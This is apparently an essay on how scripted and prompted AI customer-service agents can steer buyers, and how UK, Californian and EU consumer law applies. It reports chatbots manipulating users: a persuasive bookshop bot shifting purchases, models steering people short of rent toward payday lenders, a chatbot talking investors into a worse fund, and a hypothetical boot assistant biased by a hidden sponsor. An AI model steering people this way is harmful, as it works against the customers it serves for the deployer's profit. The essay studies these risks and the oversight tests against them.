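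Dennis, Diamond and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Prompting Obsoletes Agent Orchestration for Procedural Tasks*, found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better with the whole procedure in its prompt than under an outside controller. It failed in 11.5% of simulated travel bookings, against 24% with the controller, and in 5% of insurance claims, against 17%. Claude also graded the conversations, but the results were broadly the same when GPT-4.1 served as a second grader. However, the controller relied on the model to choose every branch, which created extra chances for error. Agent Script can instead choose a branch with a fixed condition.

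A business with a strong model may therefore gain little accuracy from controlling every step, and may lose some. Fixed rules are much easier to justify at the few steps where a mistake costs money or breaks the law. None of these studies tested Agent Script with real customers.

### What the rules secure, and for whom

If the developers wrote the refund script's conditions correctly, the outdoor shop can be confident that no refund above $200 goes out without staff approval and that no order is refunded twice. In a pilot run by Schabert and Peters, a customer service procedure checked whether to escalate a case before checking whether it was resolved, so agents wrongly escalated cases. Another AI agent found the fault using the records of each step and reordered the checks within a minute. Like a wrong line in a scripted chatbot, the error was systematic and easy to correct once found.

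Rules can also fix the wording of a required statement, but only if the software sends the text itself. In Salesforce's bank transfer example, the script assembles a message about insufficient funds from stored figures, but the model delivers it and can shorten it or add so much reassurance that the user misses the point.

The script leaves tone and emphasis to the model, as Salesforce recommends. At step 5 of the refund, the model could write "You can have $180 back on your card." It could also write that store credit would be ready for the customer's next trip, and mention the card refund last. Both replies follow every rule in the script. If the second persuades more customers to take credit, the shop keeps their money without refusing anyone a refund. The bookshop chatbots had the same freedom over emphasis, and many people chose the books they promoted.

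A deployer can also write a manipulative rule. For example, a rule could make a subscription's cancellation tool available only after the customer has refused three offers. The code would enforce this for every customer, and the model could tailor each new offer to what the customer had just said about why they were leaving. A traditional script can require three offers but can't tailor them, and a model working from a prompt might stop after one. An inspector with access to the script would find the rule at once, but customers can't read it.

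Salesforce's own service agent shows how hard it is to write loyalty to a company as a fixed rule. After the agent recommended competitors' software, Salesforce gave it a rule never to mention another company's product. That made it useless to customers who wanted to connect Salesforce to software they already owned. The company replaced the rule with an instruction to act in the customer's best interest while keeping its identity as a Salesforce employee. These aims conflict whenever a competitor's product would suit the customer better, and the instruction leaves the choice between them to the model. Customers probably expect Salesforce's agent to favour Salesforce, but they would have less reason to expect favouritism from an agent that presents itself as a neutral adviser.

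Customers also can't tell which parts of a reply the rules determine. The $180 in the refund conversation comes from the order, while the sentence about when the money will arrive may be the model's guess, but both are written with the same confidence. A customer who finds the agent's figures reliable may trust its guesses and recommendations just as much.

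## Consumer law on chatbots that sell and advise

A business that builds an agent with Agent Script chooses some of the rules the agent must follow, but consumer law imposes others, such as the ban on misleading customers. On 9 March 2026 the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law in the United Kingdom, published guidance for businesses that use AI agents and a research paper on the risks to consumers. California and the European Union have passed laws specifically about bots and AI. Among the rules in force in December 2026, the general rules on unfair selling cover biased product advice much better than those written for AI.

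### What the CMA expects of businesses

Under the CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), a business is responsible for its AI agent as it would be for an employee, even if another company designed or supplied the agent. The Canadian tribunal treated Air Canada's chatbot in much the same way. In Tessa's case, the charity said that its supplier had never mentioned the generative feature. That would be a poor excuse in the UK, because the CMA warns that a business may break the law if it doesn't check what its supplier has done.

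The CMA advises businesses to disclose, train and monitor their AI agents, and to correct them quickly. A business should tell customers that they are dealing with AI if knowing this might affect their decisions. In the 2019 experiment, far fewer people bought when the loan bot said at the start of the call that it was a bot, so the lender would have failed this test by keeping that secret.

The CMA uses "training" to include choosing the agent's data and prompts and testing the agent before customers use it. The agent should respect cancellation rights, obtain any consent the law requires, and avoid misleading people through what it says or leaves out. The CMA suggests A/B testing, in which different customers get different versions. Businesses also use A/B tests to find the version that sells most, so a test protects customers only if someone reads the winning version's messages to them.

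After launch, a person with suitable experience should regularly review the agent's conversations. For a refund agent, this means checking that its decisions fit each request and the applicable time limits. Such reviews will catch common errors but can easily miss rare ones. When a problem appears, the business should change the agent's prompts or procedures quickly, especially if the agent talks to many people or to vulnerable ones.

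In one of the CMA's examples, which comes close to sponsored advice, a service uses an AI agent to find customers the cheapest deals. The service should disclose how much of the market it searched, how it ranks the results, and any links it has with suppliers.

A business that breaks consumer law can be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and may have to compensate customers. The law firm Ashurst notes in *Free agent?* that the CMA can impose these fines directly under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024. The guidance creates no new offences. Another law firm, Cripps, interprets the two papers as a sign that the CMA will pay closer attention to businesses' AI agents (*Agentic AI and consumers*, 2026).

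### Manipulation and over-reliance in the research paper

The CMA's *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026) is mainly about agents that may soon switch a household's energy supplier or buy its groceries. One risk it describes is that such an agent will not be a "faithful servant". If a company has optimised the agent for sales or engagement, it could steer people towards products that earn the company more but suit them less. This steering becomes harder to see as the agent adapts more closely to each person.

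The CMA warns that people who delegate decisions to an AI agent for a long time may defer to it too readily and become worse at noticing its mistakes. It suggests clear limits on what the agent may do, prompts that bring the user back into the decision, and ways to override the agent. In a case study of an agent that manages someone's shopping and finances, the CMA lists hidden incentives and biased recommendations among the legal risks. It recommends that the agent disclose incentives and ask for confirmation before high-risk actions.

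The paper describes possible harms but reports no experiments on how large they are. The bookshop experiment is stronger evidence. Its persuasive chatbot changed many people's choices even though it could not buy anything, which suggests that the CMA may be focusing too much on future risks.

In the CMA's view, an agent probably breaks consumer law if it steers, pressures or misleads consumers in ways that harm their economic interests. This depends on the effect on people's decisions, so a shop could break the law without anyone there intending to manipulate customers. In that respect, the law is close to Michael Klenk's account of manipulation as careless influence.

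The CMA seems less sure whether this is enough. In the paper's summary, it asks whether current protections are fit for purpose, but in the conclusion it calls them a strong foundation. It rejects "heavy-handed, sweeping regulation" as bad for innovation and growth.

### California's two bot laws

California's SB 1001, in force since July 2019, forbids using a bot online to mislead people into thinking it is not a machine. The ban applies only if the aim is to knowingly deceive them about the content of its messages in order to get them to buy something or to influence their vote. A business that clearly discloses the bot is not liable under this law, whatever the bot says.

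This rule is narrow. A prosecutor would have to prove both intent to mislead and knowing deception, so a shop that forgot to label its assistant would probably not be liable. The rule also applies only "online", meaning on websites and apps, so it probably excludes phone calls like the lender's.

SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, covers companion chatbots, meaning AI systems that can meet a user's social needs and keep up a relationship over many conversations. If a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must say clearly that it is not one. Operators must also have a procedure for conversations about suicide and self-harm. If they know a user is a minor, they must by default remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. Anyone harmed when an operator breaks the law can sue for their losses or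 $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

The law does not prohibit companion chatbots from making users feel guilty for leaving. An earlier version of the bill would have required operators to take reasonable steps to prevent chatbots from giving unpredictable rewards or encouraging more use, but the legislature removed that requirement. The remaining notices would have done little for the people who talked to Jessie, the experimental companion, because they already knew it was an AI.

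### The EU's AI Act

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique is meant to materially distort a person's behaviour, or does so, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. A parallel ban covers systems that exploit someone's age, disability, or social or economic situation. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

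"Purposefully" seems to require intent, although *Manipulation and the AI Act* argues that a regulator could infer it. The requirement of significant harm is harder to meet. The Act's preamble says that lawful, ordinary advertising is not in itself manipulative.

The ban fits the case of a chatbot that sends people who are short of rent money to payday lenders, as most models did when Wu and colleagues tested them, much better than the case of a reader who pays $7 for a novel they like slightly less. The reader has not suffered significant harm, but a payday loan could add to the debts of someone already in financial trouble.

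Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires companies to design AI systems that talk to people to tell users they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026, and breaching it can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying other parts of the Act, mainly the rules for high-risk systems, but not this duty. Article 50 doesn't require a chatbot to reveal who pays for its recommendations.

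### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, a general consumer law, already covers chatbots. The UK's rules were originally based on it. On 11 November 2026, the Commission proposed to replace the directive with a regulation, the Digital Fairness Act. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, have not yet taken positions. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the rules would apply 12 months after the act enters into force, so they cannot take effect before late 2027. The Commission itself could fine companies up to 6% of worldwide turnover in some cross-border cases.

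Article 10 of the proposal would ban online interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. An annex lists ten designs that would always be illegal, including repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026, *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*). An agent's script that withheld the cancellation tool until a customer had refused three offers would probably count as such an attempt.

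The proposal could also reach companion apps. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* that the proposal counts continuing to use a service as a commercial decision. A regulator could therefore object to a manipulative reply to a user's "goodbye" even if the user bought nothing. But for addictive features, including some AI interactions, Domínguez de Olazábal finds that the proposal mostly requires only a way to turn them off.

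Article 26 covers software that can make contracts for a consumer, including a shop's own assistant if it can place orders. Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), by lawyers at William Fry, explains that the customer would choose on first use whether to confirm every purchase, only some, or none. If the agent's provider earns a payment for proposing a purchase, or has a conflict of interest with the merchant, the agent would have to disclose this and get the customer's confirmation, whichever setting the customer chose.

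### A truthful but biased assistant

Suppose a bootmaker pays an outdoor shop to promote its boots. The shop's assistant introduces itself as an AI. When a customer asks about boots for a wet trip in March, it says the sponsored pair will keep their feet dry and comfortable through long days in the rain. It describes a cheaper pair, which is just as dry and comfortable, only as "a waterproof boot in brown". Everything the assistant says is true, but it does not mention the payment.

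| Rule | What a regulator or claimant would have to prove | Does it reach the assistant? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| UK consumer law | The shop left out or obscured information that the average customer needed, and this was likely to change their decision | Probably |
| EU directive of 2005 | Much the same | Probably |
| SB 1001 | The shop hid that the assistant was a bot and knowingly deceived customers to make a sale | No, it disclosed the bot |
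| SB 243 | The assistant is a companion chatbot | No, the law exempts bots used only for customer service or business operations |
| AI Act, Article 5 | A manipulative technique impaired the customer's decision and made significant harm likely | Almost certainly not |
| AI Act, Article 50 | Customers did not learn that it was an AI, and this was not obvious | No, it told them |
| Digital Fairness Act, Article 10 (proposed) | The interface was likely to deceive or manipulate customers | Probably |
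| Digital Fairness Act, Article 26 (proposed) | The assistant could place orders, and the shop earned money for proposing the boots without saying so or asking for confirmation | Only if it can place orders |

The three disclosure rules from California and the AI Act cover only the assistant's first sentence, where it says it is an AI. Other American laws against deceptive advertising could still apply to the hidden payment.

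To win under UK law, the CMA would need evidence about the average customer, which an experiment like the bookshop's could provide. It would not need to show that the shop meant to mislead anyone, or find a particular customer who bought the wrong boots.

The CMA would also have to connect the assistant's tone to the payment. An instruction in the system prompt to favour sponsors would be the simplest evidence. Without one, investigators with access to the system could ask the same questions many times, then mark the cheaper boots as sponsored and repeat the questions. If the assistant then praised the cheaper pair instead, the quality of the boots could not explain the change. Someone who sees only finished conversations can't run this test, so they can't rule out that the assistant had good reasons to prefer the first pair.

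The CMA would have a much harder case if the shop labelled the boots "Sponsored". Because the label discloses the payment, the CMA would have to argue that the conversation as a whole still misled customers, who could not know that the dull description of the other pair also depended on the payment. The EU directive allows for this argument, since a presentation can be misleading even when its facts are correct. But the directive also permits ordinary advertising exaggeration, and the CMA's guidance does not cover describing one product more enthusiastically than another. If labels have as little effect in real shops as they did in the bookshop experiment, a shop could meet its clearest legal duty, to disclose the payment, and still keep most of its advantage.

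General consumer law and SB 1001 would apply equally to a scripted assistant with the same bias. The AI Act leaves out software that only carries out rules written by people, so it would not cover a simple keyword bot. The Digital Fairness Act's definition is wider. Dolejš's *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act* cites the law firm Bristows for the view that Article 26 may also cover shopping tools built on fixed rules.

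### Whether existing law is enough

*The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth* (Goutbeek, 2025) reports that Apple, Google and TikTok told the European Commission that EU law already dealt with the harms it had in mind. The companies have a financial interest in avoiding new rules, but they have a point. Broad rules against misleading customers have remained in use through several changes in technology, and they apply to the boots assistant even though nobody wrote them with language models in mind. A detailed list of banned tactics is easier to work around. The Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) cites a review that found the existing principles still sound, though with gaps and legal uncertainties.

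Domínguez de Olazábal, who advises the campaign group European Digital Rights, accepts that existing law often already prohibits deceptive design, but argues that such designs spread anyway because regulators had to prove unfairness through complex assessments. Unfairness is harder to prove with a generative assistant. An investigator can take a screenshot of a misleading button, but needs many conversations and access to the system to show that an assistant's tone changes according to what earns the company money.

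The DSA Observatory (2026), a research project on EU platform law, argues that harmful design stems from the provider's commercial interests and that the Digital Fairness Act should address this source. A duty of loyalty to users would do this most directly. The legal scholar Jack Balkin argued in 2016 that online companies holding people's data should owe them duties like those of doctors and lawyers, who may not use a client's confidences against the client. Lina Khan and David Pozen objected in 2019 that company directors already owe loyalty to shareholders, and that a business that depends on advertising cannot easily serve both shareholders and users.

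Article 26's rule on conflicts of interest, which lawyers writing for Legal 500 describe as a duty of loyalty, is a weak version of that duty. It lets an agent recommend the worse boots as long as it reveals the payment and the customer agrees, whereas a loyal adviser would not recommend them at all. Given how little the bookshop's labels achieved, many customers would probably agree. Article 26 also excludes financial services, so it would not have covered the chatbot that talked investors into the worse fund.

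The rule may do more through its effect on business models. An agent funded by subscriptions could buy household supplies without interrupting the customer, while one funded by commissions would have to ask each time. Customers who want to delegate their shopping would therefore have a reason to prefer the subscription agent. Dolejš reports that Christoph Busch, a law professor whose work is cited in the Commission's impact assessment, calls the rules on agents the most innovative part of the proposal. Busch is not a neutral judge, because he had argued for explicit rules on such agents in a paper summarised in MLex's *Regulate autonomous AI agents under EU Digital Fairness Act, research paper says* (2025).

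A full duty of loyalty makes most sense for assistants that present themselves as neutral, such as comparison services and general chatbots. It would be odd to impose it on a shop, because the shop's assistant would have to send customers to a competitor whenever the competitor had a better product. Greubel and colleagues' proposal is narrower and easier to apply. It would require a firm to justify recommending a product that is certain to leave the customer worse off.

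The law could also require companies to separate advice from promotion by keeping information about sponsors from the model that gives the advice. OpenAI says it already does this by default in ChatGPT. EU law has a similar rule for human investment advisers. Those who call themselves independent may not keep commissions from the firms whose products they recommend.

Separation would be easier to enforce than loyalty, because an inspector could check what information reaches the model instead of judging the tone of thousands of replies. The inspector would also have to check the model's training and the catalogue search, since a shop could build bias into either. House brands are harder to deal with, because a shop may earn more on each pair of its own boots even though no sponsor pays it to promote them. A rule that covers only payments from other companies would let the shop's assistant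 keep favouring those boots.
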